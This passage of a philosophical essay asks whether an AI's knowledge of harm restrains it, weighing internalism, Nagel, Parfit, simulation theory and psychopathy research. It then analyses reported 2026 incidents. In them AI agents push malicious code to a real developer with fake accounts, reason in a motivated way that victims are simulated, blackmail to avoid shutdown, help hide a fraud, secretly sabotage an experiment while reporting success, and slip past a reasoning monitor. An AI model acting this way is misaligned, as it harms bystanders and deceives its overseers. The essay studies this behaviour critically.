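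But Jones's judgement was about right and wrong, while step 4 provides only the belief that somebody will suffer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares ordinary factual beliefs to the belief that an antibiotic will cure an infection, which doesn't by itself move anyone to take the antibiotic. The belief that a lie will make Martin miserable seems similar. An AI could hold it and still judge the lie permissible, perhaps because it planned to spend his money on malaria nets, or it might make no moral judgement at all. People have often recognised that they were causing terrible suffering and thought the victims deserved it.

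So an internalist who wants to defend step 5 must also assume that any agent that recognises serious psychological harm will judge it wrong to cause it. Even then, the resulting motive could be too weak to change what the agent does, as a weight on harm below 0.002 would be in the earlier choice between a manipulative plan and an honest one. The philosopher J. L. Mackie attributed to Plato the view that anyone who truly grasps the good will pursue it whatever their other inclinations. Such a motive would be strong enough, but contemporary philosophers almost universally reject this view.

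### The amoralist

Externalists think they can describe a person who refutes internalism. David Brink asks readers to imagine an *amoralist*, someone who regards moral demands as genuine, not just conventional, but doesn't care about them. Sigrún Svavarsdóttir's work includes a similar character, Patrick, who appears to be good at moral thinking but shows no tendency to care about the results, according to the online philosophy review service BEARS. Externalists also appeal to everyday examples. Bromwich (2013) mentions people with depression, who may judge that they ought to do something but feel no motivation to do it.

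Internalists usually answer that amoralists don't really make moral judgements. R. M. Hare suggested that they use "wrong" in an "inverted commas" sense, to mean what other people call wrong. An unrepentant burglar who hopes for a shorter sentence might use the word this way in court.

This answer may save internalism, but it doesn't help Martin. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung (2024) imagines a superintelligence that says killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips. Even a strong internalist can accept that this might happen, because internalism implies only that the statement wasn't a sincere moral judgement. Dung adds that this "is not comforting".

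*Recent Work on Motivational Internalism* (Björklund, Björnsson and colleagues, 2011) reports Jon Tresan's comparison between moral judgements and planets. It is necessarily true that planets orbit stars, because astronomers wouldn't call them planets otherwise, but the name doesn't hold them in orbit. Similarly, a state of mind might count as a moral judgement only if a motive accompanies it, even though the judgement didn't produce the motive. If so, improving an AI's moral knowledge wouldn't make it safe. Someone would have to supply the motive another way, and the AI's state of mind could then count as a moral judgement.

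Dung is responding to an argument by Olle Häggström that combines three popular views: there are objective moral truths (moral realism), it is possible to know them, and judging an act wrong always gives an agent a motive not to do it (internalism). If all three are true, a superintelligence would know what is right and have a motive to do it. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. The share who accept both could be from about 7% to 41%, and Dung suspects that realists are more likely than others to reject internalism.

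Many internalists hold weaker versions, which would help even less. Björklund and colleagues describe *conditional* internalism, on which a moral judgement motivates only people who meet some condition, such as being psychologically normal or practically rational. It is hard to say what would count as psychologically normal for a chatbot trained to raise revenue. On *deferred* internalism, someone can make a moral judgement without being moved if they used to be moved by such judgements, or if other people in their community usually are. An AI that learned the word "wrong" from human writing might meet the community version of this test, because the people who wrote the text were usually moved by their moral judgements. It could then sincerely judge that it was wronging Martin and have no motive to stop.

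### Pain as a reason for anyone

Thomas Nagel and Derek Parfit offer a better defence of step 5, because they start from what pain is like and don't rely on what counts as a moral judgement. In 1970 Nagel argued that reasons to act need not come from present desires. For example, someone who will have severe toothache next month has a reason to see a dentist now, even if she doesn't yet care about next month's pain. Recognising the reason can give her the desire to go.

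Nagel then extended this from other times to other people. If a stranger were standing on your foot, you would probably think he had a reason to move, not just that you wanted him to. But you are only one person among many, so if your pain gives him a reason to move, his pain gives you one when you stand on his foot. On this view, anyone who fully accepts that other people are equally real has a reason to care about those people's pain.

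Parfit's example of a man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays supports a similar conclusion. The man knows that the pain will be agony, that it will happen to him and that the calendar is only a convention. He has made neither of the mistakes that Hume thinks can make a preference unreasonable, but his preference still looks irrational. Parfit argues that what agony is like gives him a reason to avoid it on any day. If Parfit is right, Hume was also wrong about the scratched finger, and an AI that would ruin millions of lives for titanium cubes might be making the same sort of error as the man.

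A defender of step 5 can add that a superintelligence would notice the error, because it would have to master mathematics, physics and politics, and it would be odd if it could not reason about ethics too. Dung reports a version of this argument from Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon, who argue that if humans can ask whether their goals are sensible, a superintelligence can too. Dung also mentions Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists supported the Nazis, with Werner Heisenberg as perhaps the most striking exception. This is weak evidence about machines, because all those scientists had ordinary human attachments before they did any reasoning.

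### Why reasoning might not get there

Two good reasoners who start from different premises may never agree. In his 1994 book *The Moral Problem*, Michael Smith argued that fully rational people would come to want the same things, which would make some goals right for everyone. Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, concedes that this argument fails and uses two invented philosophers to explain why. Shinger is a utilitarian, who judges acts by the total good they do, and Shcanlon thinks morality consists of principles that people can justify to each other. Both are excellent at philosophy, and each has considered the other's premises and found grounds to reject them. Nobody can say which of them reasons ideally without first assuming an answer to the question they disagree about. An AI that began by valuing only cubes could likewise become more consistent without starting to value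 people.

Smith now makes a different argument, comparing agents to parasites, which are better or worse as parasites depending on how well they live off their hosts. An agent is better as an agent the more reliably it does what it has reason to do, and it can't do this reliably if its later self or other agents interfere. Smith concludes that ideal agents would want everyone to be able to learn about the world and satisfy their desires, and would also want not to interfere with anyone's use of these abilities. These two desires would rule out most takeovers.

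An agent could also protect itself by dominating everyone else. Smith replies that such an agent depends on luck, since it would fail in similar circumstances where it had less power. That seems a fair criticism of a human tyrant, but it is less convincing for an AI with an overwhelming and lasting advantage.

Even if Smith is right, his argument shows only that an AI without these desires would be a defective agent. Sharks are agents too, on his account, and they don't respond to criticism. Smith distinguishes a *normative reason*, which justifies an act, from a *motivating reason*, which explains it. MIT OpenCourseWare illustrates this with an example like Nagel's, in which you have a normative reason to get off someone's foot, but if you want to hurt them, that desire is your motivating reason for staying there. Parfit also distinguished the two, and thought that someone could know about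 a reason without being moved by it. The pain that the chatbot causes Martin may give it an excellent reason to stop without influencing what it does.

Smith imagines a man who closes the gap by pinching himself whenever he notices that he is about to act against his own best reasons. The pain brings his desires into line with those reasons. An AI could work similarly if it believed that it had a reason to spare Martin and had some mechanism that made it act on such beliefs. Engineers might be able to build such a mechanism, but the AI wouldn't acquire it just by learning more about Martin.

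### Whether a superintelligence would reconsider its goals

Dung accepts that a superintelligence might be the best in the world at answering questions about what it ought to do. But like the mind that makes titanium cubes for their own sake, it might have no motive to act on the answers or change its goal.

Humans change their goals after thinking about them, so Dung has to explain why a machine would be different. One explanation is that a machine's final goal may be more like hunger or the need to breathe than like a career plan. People don't reason themselves out of needing food, and someone on hunger strike still gets hungry. The other is that humans and AI systems are very different, so intelligence and final goals might be connected in humans but independent in AI systems.

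Dung assumes that something can motivate a superintelligence only if it serves a goal the system already has. This is very close to the Humean theory, which Nagel rejects, so Dung's argument can't refute Nagel by itself. But Nagel's followers would still have to explain how a conclusion about reasons could change the behaviour of a machine that nobody built to follow such conclusions.

The way developers train AI provides separate evidence. In standard reinforcement learning, they can choose almost any measure of success and train a system to score highly on it. Some systems trained on video games have become very good at a pointless task, going round in circles forever to collect points. Dung admits that this may not carry over to a superintelligence. No one knows whether training on a narrow reward could make a system able to handle a wide range of real tasks, and systems trained in other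 ways may not have goals in the same sense.

Dung thinks that critics should therefore try to show that an agent can't learn certain abilities unless it has certain goals. The philosopher Peter Railton has suggested something close to this. Drawing partly on research into psychopathy, he hypothesizes that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to ethically relevant features of a situation depend on each other, so it would be hard to remove the second without damaging the first. If he is right, a superintelligence without moral sensitivity would be possible but unlikely, and step 5 would be a reasonable guess about how AI tends to develop. Fox and Shulman (2010) are more pessimistic. In *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, they consider three ways greater intelligence could lead to better behaviour, including that the AI comes to value human welfare for its own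 sake, and argue that these are either insufficient or unlikely unless designers deliberately provide for them.

### Understanding pain by simulating it

In all these arguments, understanding other people means having beliefs about them. In the 1980s the philosophers Robert Gordon and Alvin Goldman proposed that people often understand each other by *simulation* instead. To work out how Ana feels after the meeting, Tom imagines a manager criticising him in front of his own team and notices how he responds. He doesn't need a theory of humiliation, just as an engineer with a wind tunnel doesn't need to solve the equations for airflow to find out how a wing behaves. In Goldman's version, people feed pretend beliefs and desires into the mental machinery they use for their own decisions, but run it "offline", so that it produces a prediction about someone else instead of an action.

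Goldman supported the theory with cases of people who stopped feeling fear or disgust after brain damage and also became bad at recognising that emotion in other people's faces. We would expect this if they had been using their own emotion to recognise it in others. The theory less clearly covers more complicated predictions, such as how Ana will vote at the next board meeting, because Tom may rely on general knowledge about people like her.

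If the theory is right about pain, it supports step 5 in a way that Hume's argument seemed to rule out. Tom finds out how much Ana hurts by hurting a little himself, and he already has a motive to avoid being hurt. The simulation makes use of that motive, so no belief has to move him by itself. This is also the most natural way to read Sutskever's suggestion about a shared circuit.

But simulating someone else's mind is useful for prediction only if the simulation stays fairly separate from the simulator's own choices. Someone who predicts that a friend will cross the road to avoid a dog doesn't cross it too. A negotiator who imagines how badly the other side wants a deal would do her job worse if she started wanting it for them. A torturer can use his own sense of pain to work out what will hurt most. So an AI under pressure to predict people accurately might get better at using simulated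 feelings as information while keeping them separate from its own choices.

How much this matters depends on how strongly the simulated distress affects the AI's own choices. Suppose each unit of the AI's own distress lowers a plan's score by 0.01, and a share k of the distress it simulates counts as its own. The manipulative plan, with 100 units of harm, then scores 0.9 − k. If k is 0.25, that plan scores 0.65 and the AI chooses the honest one, which scores 0.7. If k is only 0.1, the manipulative plan scores 0.8 and the AI manipulates Martin.

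The AI could also avoid the leak by simulating Martin once, recording that the request will cause him 100 units of distress, and using that number from then on. People do something similar when they cross the street to avoid seeing a beggar. Their discomfort motivates them to stop feeling it, and helping is only one way to do that.

*Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, from If Anyone Builds It, describes an AI that simulates a mind with different goals without adopting those goals. The AI wants only titanium cubes, and it considers rebuilding itself to pursue happiness instead. It correctly predicts that its future self would be happy and would never want to change back. It also predicts that this self would make fewer cubes, so it stays as it is. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to a pill that would make you obsessed with cubes. You can predict that you would be glad you had taken it and still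 have no reason to take it now.

A simulation theorist could object that a machine that has never been happy can't simulate happiness, and so doesn't understand what it is turning down. But the machine may not need to simulate happiness to understand it, just as a dentist can understand toothache without having had one. Simulation gives an agent a motive only if it uses mechanisms that already influence the agent's choices. The simulation theorist's argument therefore doesn't apply to an AI that predicts pain without such mechanisms, however good its predictions are.

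Language models might be somewhere in between, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 reuses the same emotion patterns for different speakers. But a shared pattern for distress could just be an efficient way to store information. To support step 5, the pattern would have to make the model avoid causing distress even when it would gain from causing it.

### What would rescue step 5

A follower of Hume can accept that knowledge of harm restrains an AI that already wants people to be well. But to defend step 5, they would have to show that every AI able to take over will have that desire. They might argue that training on human writing tends to instil it, but that could stop being true if developers changed their training methods.

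Internalists would have to show that an AI that recognises harm also judges it wrong, and that this judgement outweighs whatever the AI would gain. They couldn't rely on the AI's moral statements, since an amoralist would make the same ones. Followers of Nagel and Parfit have to defend the claim that suffering gives every agent a reason, whatever it wants. They must also explain how an AI with strange starting points would discover this, and why the discovery would change what it does.

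The simulation theory is the easiest of these to test, because it makes a claim about how a system works. Researchers could look for the mechanism that makes an AI avoid bad outcomes for itself, weaken it, and see whether the AI became worse at predicting people's distress. If its predictions stayed accurate, the AI could evidently understand distress without that mechanism. If they got worse, understanding distress and avoiding bad outcomes would be connected, at least in that system. Researchers would still have to find out whether the AI could simulate distress without the simulation affecting its decisions.

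## Evidence from people and AI systems that knowledge of harm and restraint can separate

Researchers can't ethically remove someone's concern for others to see whether that person still understands them, but psychologists have tested what people with the least concern know about others. Most of this work is about *psychopathy*, a personality condition whose features include callousness, a lack of empathy and a readiness to manipulate people. More recently, AI companies and a government institute have compared AI systems' statements about harm with the systems' actions.

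### Boys who care less about their victims

Jones, Happé and colleagues (2010), in *Feeling, caring, knowing*, tested 96 boys aged 9 to 16. They used teachers' ratings to place 21 in a group with psychopathic tendencies, meaning that the boys had conduct problems and also seemed callous and unemotional. Another 23 had conduct problems without the callousness, 21 had a diagnosis of autism, and 31 formed a comparison group.

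The boys did a harder version of the Sally-Anne test, in which a boy hides chocolate from a girl. They had to say where the girl thought the chocolate was. They then learned that she had secretly watched the boy through a window, and had to say where he thought she would look. In a second task, they described cartoons of two triangles whose movements suggest, for example, that one is tricking the other. They also rated how afraid or guilty they would feel in various situations, from 1 (not at all) to 4 (a lot).

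| Group | Chocolate task (out of 14) | Triangles (out of 20) | Fear | Guilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychopathic tendencies | 14.00 | 12.26 | 2.28 | 2.89 |
| Conduct problems only | 13.65 | 13.16 | 2.54 | 3.27 |
| Autism | 13.2 | 11.19 | 3.09 | 3.43 |
| Comparison | 13.93 | 13.75 | 2.90 | 3.35 |

The boys with psychopathic tendencies got every point on the chocolate task, but nearly everyone else did too, so the task was too easy to reveal small differences. On the triangles task, these boys scored a little below the comparison boys, but with groups this small, the difference could be due to chance.

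Predicting where a girl will look for chocolate is also very different from recognising psychological harm. Another part of the study is more relevant to step 5, the claim that a system that recognises harm has a motive to avoid it. The boys read eight stories in which they were aggressive towards another boy, and rated how much they would care about the results. The researchers told them what the victim felt, so they didn't have to work it out. When the aggression was a way to get something they wanted, the boys with psychopathic tendencies said they would care less than the comparison boys about making the victim feel bad, and more about being the boss.

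The boys still reported guilt about some harms. One question asked how guilty they would feel after making fun of a quiet girl until she cried. Their average rating was close to "quite a bit" and not reliably lower than the other groups'. Jones and colleagues suspect that some boys gave the answer they thought they should. The ratings also concern imagined situations, so they are better evidence of what the boys said they cared about than of whether they would hold back.

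The boys with autism showed roughly the opposite pattern. They scored lowest on both tasks about other minds, but said they cared about victims as much as the comparison boys did. An AI could likewise be bad at predicting people and still mind hurting them once someone pointed out the harm.

Jones and colleagues warn that teaching callous boys to recognise emotions might only make them better at manipulating their victims. Similarly, teaching an AI about harm might only make it better at manipulating people if it gave harm no weight.

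### Imagining someone else's pain

Decety, Chen and colleagues (2013), in *An fMRI study of affective perspective taking in individuals with psychopathy*, looked for a similar separation in the brain. They scanned 121 male prisoners as the men looked at photographs of hands and feet, some in painful situations such as a finger caught in a door. Before each set, the researchers told the men to imagine the situations shown happening either to themselves or to someone else. On a standard clinical checklist, 37 of the men scored high for psychopathy, 44 in the middle and 40 low.

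When the high scorers imagined their own pain, the brain regions that normally respond to pain responded in the usual way, but the pattern was atypical when they imagined someone else's pain. The amygdala and the insula, which are involved in emotion, responded less in men with more of the callous and unemotional traits.

This finding counts against Sutskever's hope that a shared circuit might lead an AI to care about others. These men's brains responded when they imagined themselves in pain, but didn't respond normally when they imagined another person in the same situation. A defender of the simulation theory could reply that the men therefore didn't fully understand the other person's pain. The scans can't rule this out, because they measure brain activity, not how accurately someone judges another person's feelings.

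Research on faces and voices gives some support to that reply. Jones and colleagues cite several studies in which children with psychopathic tendencies had trouble recognising fear and sadness in other people's expressions. If the people who care least about distress are also worse at noticing it, recognising distress and caring about it may be connected, at least in humans.

In a second brain-imaging study from 2013, by Harma Meffert and colleagues, the difference in response between participants with psychopathy and controls shrank when the researchers told participants to empathise. This suggests that the weak response may be partly habit, and that some people with psychopathy may be able to share another person's feelings but not usually do so. They would probably not make the effort when it conflicted with something they wanted. But in the study by Decety and colleagues, the response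 was atypical even when participants were told to imagine someone else's pain.

### Whether manipulators understand people unusually well

In films and novels, psychopaths often understand people very well and use that understanding to ruin them. Psychologists have sometimes assumed something similar. Jones and colleagues thought it unsurprising that adults with psychopathy can take another person's perspective, because manipulating others requires it. Their reasoning applies step 3 of the argument to humans.

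The evidence as a whole doesn't fit this picture. *Psychopathic traits and theory of mind task performance* (Song, Jones and colleagues, 2023) combined 142 results from 42 studies with 7,463 participants. On average, people with more psychopathic traits did worse on tests of theory of mind, whether the tests were about emotions or beliefs, and whether researchers measured psychopathy with a questionnaire or a clinical checklist. The impairment was larger for the interpersonal and emotional traits, which include callousness, than for an impulsive and antisocial way of life.

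For step 3, this suggests that people don't need exceptional insight to exploit others. Someone who asks fifty acquaintances for a loan he will never repay may need only a plausible story, a lack of embarrassment and three people who say yes. But Song and colleagues' result concerns traits, including a readiness to manipulate people, rather than success at manipulation. All the men Decety and colleagues scanned were in prison, so this research may not apply well to people who deceive others for decades without getting caught. A long deception of wary people, which a takeover might require, could still take unusual insight.

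The result is less helpful to people who reject step 5. Psychopaths would be a clear example of knowledge without restraint if they understood others perfectly and didn't care. But if they tend to understand less as well as care less, a defender of step 5 can suggest that better understanding would have made them kinder. The result also makes Peter Railton's hypothesis that moral sensitivity and general learning depend on each other look a little more plausible.

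But the correlation doesn't show whether understanding others leads people to care about them or the reverse. People who care about others have a reason to pay attention to them, so they may get more practice at working out what others feel. If so, caring produces the understanding, and the link needn't hold for AI. Training rewards a language model for accurately predicting text about grief, whether or not the model cares about the people grieving.

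The average also leaves plenty of room for individuals who understand well and care little, and step 5 allows no exceptions.

### An attack on a real person's software project

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing how well AI agents could break into computer networks by having them retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated one. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the testers had deliberately left internet access on and disabled the anti-hacking safeguards that come with the company's general-release models.

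One of the agents, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, tried the permitted methods first and failed. It then picked a real developer's online software project that it thought the target network might use. The developer had nothing to do with the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model submitted a change containing malicious code, then used fake accounts and emails to press the developer to accept it. When an outside programmer noticed the code and posted a warning, the model called the problem an honest mistake and pretended to fix it, while trying to put the code back.

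Nobody accepted the change, and UK AISI found no real-world harm. It ran the challenge 122 times with several models and counted 19 unauthorised actions on the real internet, 17 of them by Mythos 5. The episode gives some support to step 3, because the model's plan depended on people and failed when one of them read the code carefully. It matters more for step 5, because the investigators could later vary what the model knew.

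### Replays with a real victim

During a long task, the software that runs an agent periodically condenses the agent's earlier work into a summary, from which the agent continues. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. They added as many as 16 clarifications to it, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test and that the internet was real. In some runs, they let the model continue the task in a simulation with no internet access. In others, they asked it directly whether the attack would harm a real person and whether the task allowed it.

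The clarifications changed Mythos 5's answers but not its actions. After about four of them, it answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and fell outside the task. With all 16, it still continued the attack in each of 25 replays, counting preparation as well as attempts.

Järviniemi and colleagues then added a section to the summary instructing the model not to attack. The model still continued in 3 of 25 replays, which they find concerning, but this simple prohibition restrained it far better than 16 facts about who would get hurt. It seems to have responded much more to what it was allowed to do than to how its actions would affect people. This fits Carlsmith's view that refusing to take certain actions could protect people better than weighing outcomes.

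Mythos 5 was the most extreme case, but all seven models in the main comparison except Claude Opus 5.5 frequently continued the attack in circumstances where they said, when asked, that it would harm real people. The result depends partly on what the models were asked. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did.

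### Whether the model recognised the harm as it acted

These replays seem to directly refute step 5, since a system that calls an attack harmful carries it out anyway. A defender of step 5 could still say that the model didn't really recognise the harm when it acted.

The model might have known about the harm but not used that knowledge, like a tired doctor who forgets that two drugs are dangerous together. The replays provide some evidence for this. When a model attacked, its written reasoning mentioned possible harm to real people or systems in only 11% to 57% of cases, depending on the model. According to XenoSpectrum's summary of AISI's and Anthropic's reports, recognising harm early reduced attacks, but models almost never stopped an attack once it had begun.

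Forgetfulness doesn't explain everything, because Mythos 5's stated judgement of the situation also got worse during the task. Järviniemi and colleagues questioned it after every turn of the replays with 16 clarifications, and it answered more and more often that the maintainer was simulated, although nothing it had seen supported this.

Mythos 5's arguments were often very poor. For instance, it inferred that the developer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. It also took the fact that everything was dated 2026 as a sign that the world was artificial, although the year really was 2026. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all of which supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Less capable models used these arguments less, so lack of ability probably isn't the cause. The researchers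 call this motivated reasoning, and suspect that training favoured models that reach whatever conclusion lets them finish the task.

Motivated reasoning fits neither step 5 nor the reply that an AI could know about harm and not care. A system that gave harm no weight would not need excuses. If Mythos 5 gave harm some weight, it could either drop the plan or decide that nobody would get hurt. Making such a system care more about harm might not help, because it would then have more reason to decide that nobody would get hurt. The model may instead have learned to write acceptable-sounding reasons without caring at all, since its training text is full of people justifying what they do.

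Perhaps Mythos 5 sincerely believed that the scene was unreal. A person who shoots someone in a video game isn't showing indifference to murder, and parts of the original test were simulated. *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (Axios, 2026) reported that in August AISI's researchers did not yet know to what extent the agent had thought the scenario was fictional.

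Other incidents show that a model's beliefs about whether its surroundings are real can affect whether it stops. In September 2026, Anthropic analysed several tests in which its models had reached the real internet by accident. In one, Mythos 5 put malicious software on a public site while repeatedly stating that its surroundings were simulated. When researchers replayed the incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, it carried on, but stopped when the evidence became unambiguous. In another, an internal research model ended its attack as soon as it realised that the target was real. That may have been chance, since it usually carried on when researchers replayed the episode.

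So learning that a victim is real can sometimes restrain these models. But there is reason to doubt that Mythos 5 was simply mistaken. When Anthropic showed other copies of the model the same evidence one piece at a time, without the surrounding task, they were much more likely to conclude that it came from a real system. Mythos 5 was also more willing to admit possible harm when researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answer, which shouldn't have made a difference if its mistake was sincere.

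The remaining possibility is that the model's answers don't express anything it believes. Developers train models both to answer questions about harm sensibly and to complete long technical tasks. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training in good conduct may have carried over well to answering the questions but badly to doing the tasks. In that case, "this would harm a real person" may be only the sort of sentence the model produces when asked, much as the amoralist uses "wrong" to mean what other people call wrong. Anthropic first explained its incidents by saying that Claude thought the targets were part of a simulation, but later conceded that it had inferred too much about Claude's beliefs from what Claude said.

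People also say one thing and do another. A man who says his drinking is hurting his children and then buys another bottle probably believes what he says. We can check whether he does by looking for shame, broken resolutions or attempts to hide the bottle. The equivalent checks on a language model are much weaker. Anthropic looked at the internal activity of Mythos 5 and found weak signs that its statements sometimes conflicted with its internal state or expressed more confidence than that state indicated.

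These explanations can all be partly true, and a philosopher who holds that real recognition of harm always motivates restraint could accept any of them. But they would do little to reassure the maintainer. The argument is reassuring only if an AI's knowledge of harm affects what it does during a long and difficult task such as a takeover, because knowledge that appears only when someone asks a question would not protect anyone.

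The failure would also make an AI harder to supervise. Someone checking the reasoning of Martin's chatbot for signs that it recognised his distress might find only an argument that Martin was a test account. When Anthropic ran a monitor that reads models' reasoning on its own Mythos 5 incident, the monitor missed the incident because it concluded from the model's reasoning that no real harm was taking place.

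### Blackmail, fraud and sabotage

Blackmail is a more direct test, because the plan depends on the harm. A blackmailer who didn't expect his victim to dread exposure would have no reason to think the threat would work. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) recalls experiments that Anthropic reported in 2025, in which models from several companies played agents in fictional scenarios and blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down. In some cases, a model wrote in its reasoning that the blackmail was wrong and went ahead anyway.

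A model that does this appears to use its knowledge of harm as a tool, as Tom could if he wanted Ana's job. The scenarios were artificial, and written reasoning may not reveal why a model acts, so these experiments don't prove that the models believed they were doing wrong. But they make it hard to argue that a system will avoid a harm just because it can describe the harm and recognise it as wrong.

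Lynch and colleagues try to distinguish models that miss a harm from models that notice it and proceed. In one of their newer simulations, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 works on the laptop of a startup founder who is closing his company. He has paid himself $35,000 and asks for help with messages that leave this out. The model sent notices to 11 investors, then opened files that contained a record of the payment and a note from a lawyer. The lawyer had told the founder not to notify investors until she had approved the figures. After opening the files, the model drafted a reply to a doubtful investor that attributed the missing money to ordinary costs, and removed the payment from a spreadsheet. It refused only when the founder asked it to rewrite the minutes of a board meeting.

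In one run, GPT-5.5 never wrote that it was helping to hide a fraud. In another run of the same scenario, it recognised the problem and refused to send the notice. In a third, it sent the notice, then found stronger evidence and warned the investors without telling the founder. The model could evidently recognise the fraud, but whether it did so and what it did next varied between runs.

Recognising a wrong can also lead an AI to act against people. In another simulation, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro worked on an experiment that would remove a model's internal representations of itself. Gemini objected that the model would lose the ability to say that it withdrew its consent, but the project leader overruled the objection. Gemini secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs, sometimes by making it run without any effect and reporting success. In 8 more runs, it intervened openly without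 permission. Ten of the other models never intervened secretly, though many of them sometimes intervened openly.

These rates don't predict ordinary behaviour, because Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that would produce failures, and Gemini's output in 12 of the 20 runs mentioned that it might be in a test. But the case exposes a gap in the argument, which is reassuring only if a motive to avoid harm makes an AI leave people in charge. If an AI thinks the people in charge are causing the harm, the same motive could be a reason to deceive them or take control from them.

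### Why newer models attack less

Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models in 100 new simulated scenarios, in which the agent had a permitted target but could target an outsider instead. Anthropic makes the Mythos and Opus models, and OpenAI makes the GPT models.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason it gave when it held back |
|---|---|---|
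| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Not permitted, or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Not permitted, or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Not permitted, or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Not permitted, or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Not permitted, or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score, but GPT-5.5 mostly wrote that an attack would be too difficult. A more capable model that reasoned the same way might attack more often. The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low because the model usually ran out of memory before the end. GPT-6 Astra's 32% is hard to interpret because the model correctly stated in 89% of its runs that the results it was seeing were fabricated.

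Anthropic's models after Mythos 5 attacked much less. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better training in good conduct may have contributed, while AISI can't rule out that the newer models were careful because they recognised a test. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in a test of its conduct in only 2% of runs, far less often than the newer Anthropic models did.

A model may attack because it thinks its surroundings are fake and expects nobody to get hurt. It may also hold back because it thinks somebody is examining its conduct, which would be closer to instrumental restraint than to care.

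Suppose Opus 5 never attacks when it suspects a test of its conduct, and otherwise attacks 60% of the time, as Mythos 5 did. Its overall rate would then be 1% only if it suspected such a test in about 98% of runs. If it suspects one less often, something else must have improved as well. But Järviniemi and colleagues can count only the suspicions that a model writes down or later admits to, so they can't tell how much of the change each cause explains.

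Anthropic has some separate evidence that training helps. In a test kept out of training, its newer models showed less of the biased reasoning that Mythos 5 had used, and adding more exercises in good conduct to the training also reduced such reasoning. This improvement in how models handle evidence about harm might make them care more in practice, or it might only remove an excuse.

The improvement also depends heavily on the situation. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic replayed the July attack from one particular point, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time and three other models did so between 0% and 13% of the time. When Anthropic simulated its own earlier incident, Mythos 5 took harmful actions about 80% of the time. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time, and only after stating, correctly,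 that their surroundings were simulated. In AISI's replays, both of these models often continued an attack already under way, although they hardly ever carried one out in the new scenarios. Some of the difference arises because AISI counted preparations in the replays. The newer models may also be better at not starting an attack than at abandoning one.

Mythos 5 could already say, when asked, that such attacks hurt people, so if training did produce the improvement, it was probably not by teaching the models this. Developers seem to have changed how much that knowledge affected the models' actions, or how firmly the models kept to what their task allowed. This is encouraging for anyone trying to build restraint into an AI, but it differs from step 5, in which restraint comes with the knowledge. To find out how much of the restraint is real, testers need situations that a newer model would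 take for ordinary work, and Järviniemi and colleagues are now trying to make their simulations more realistic.
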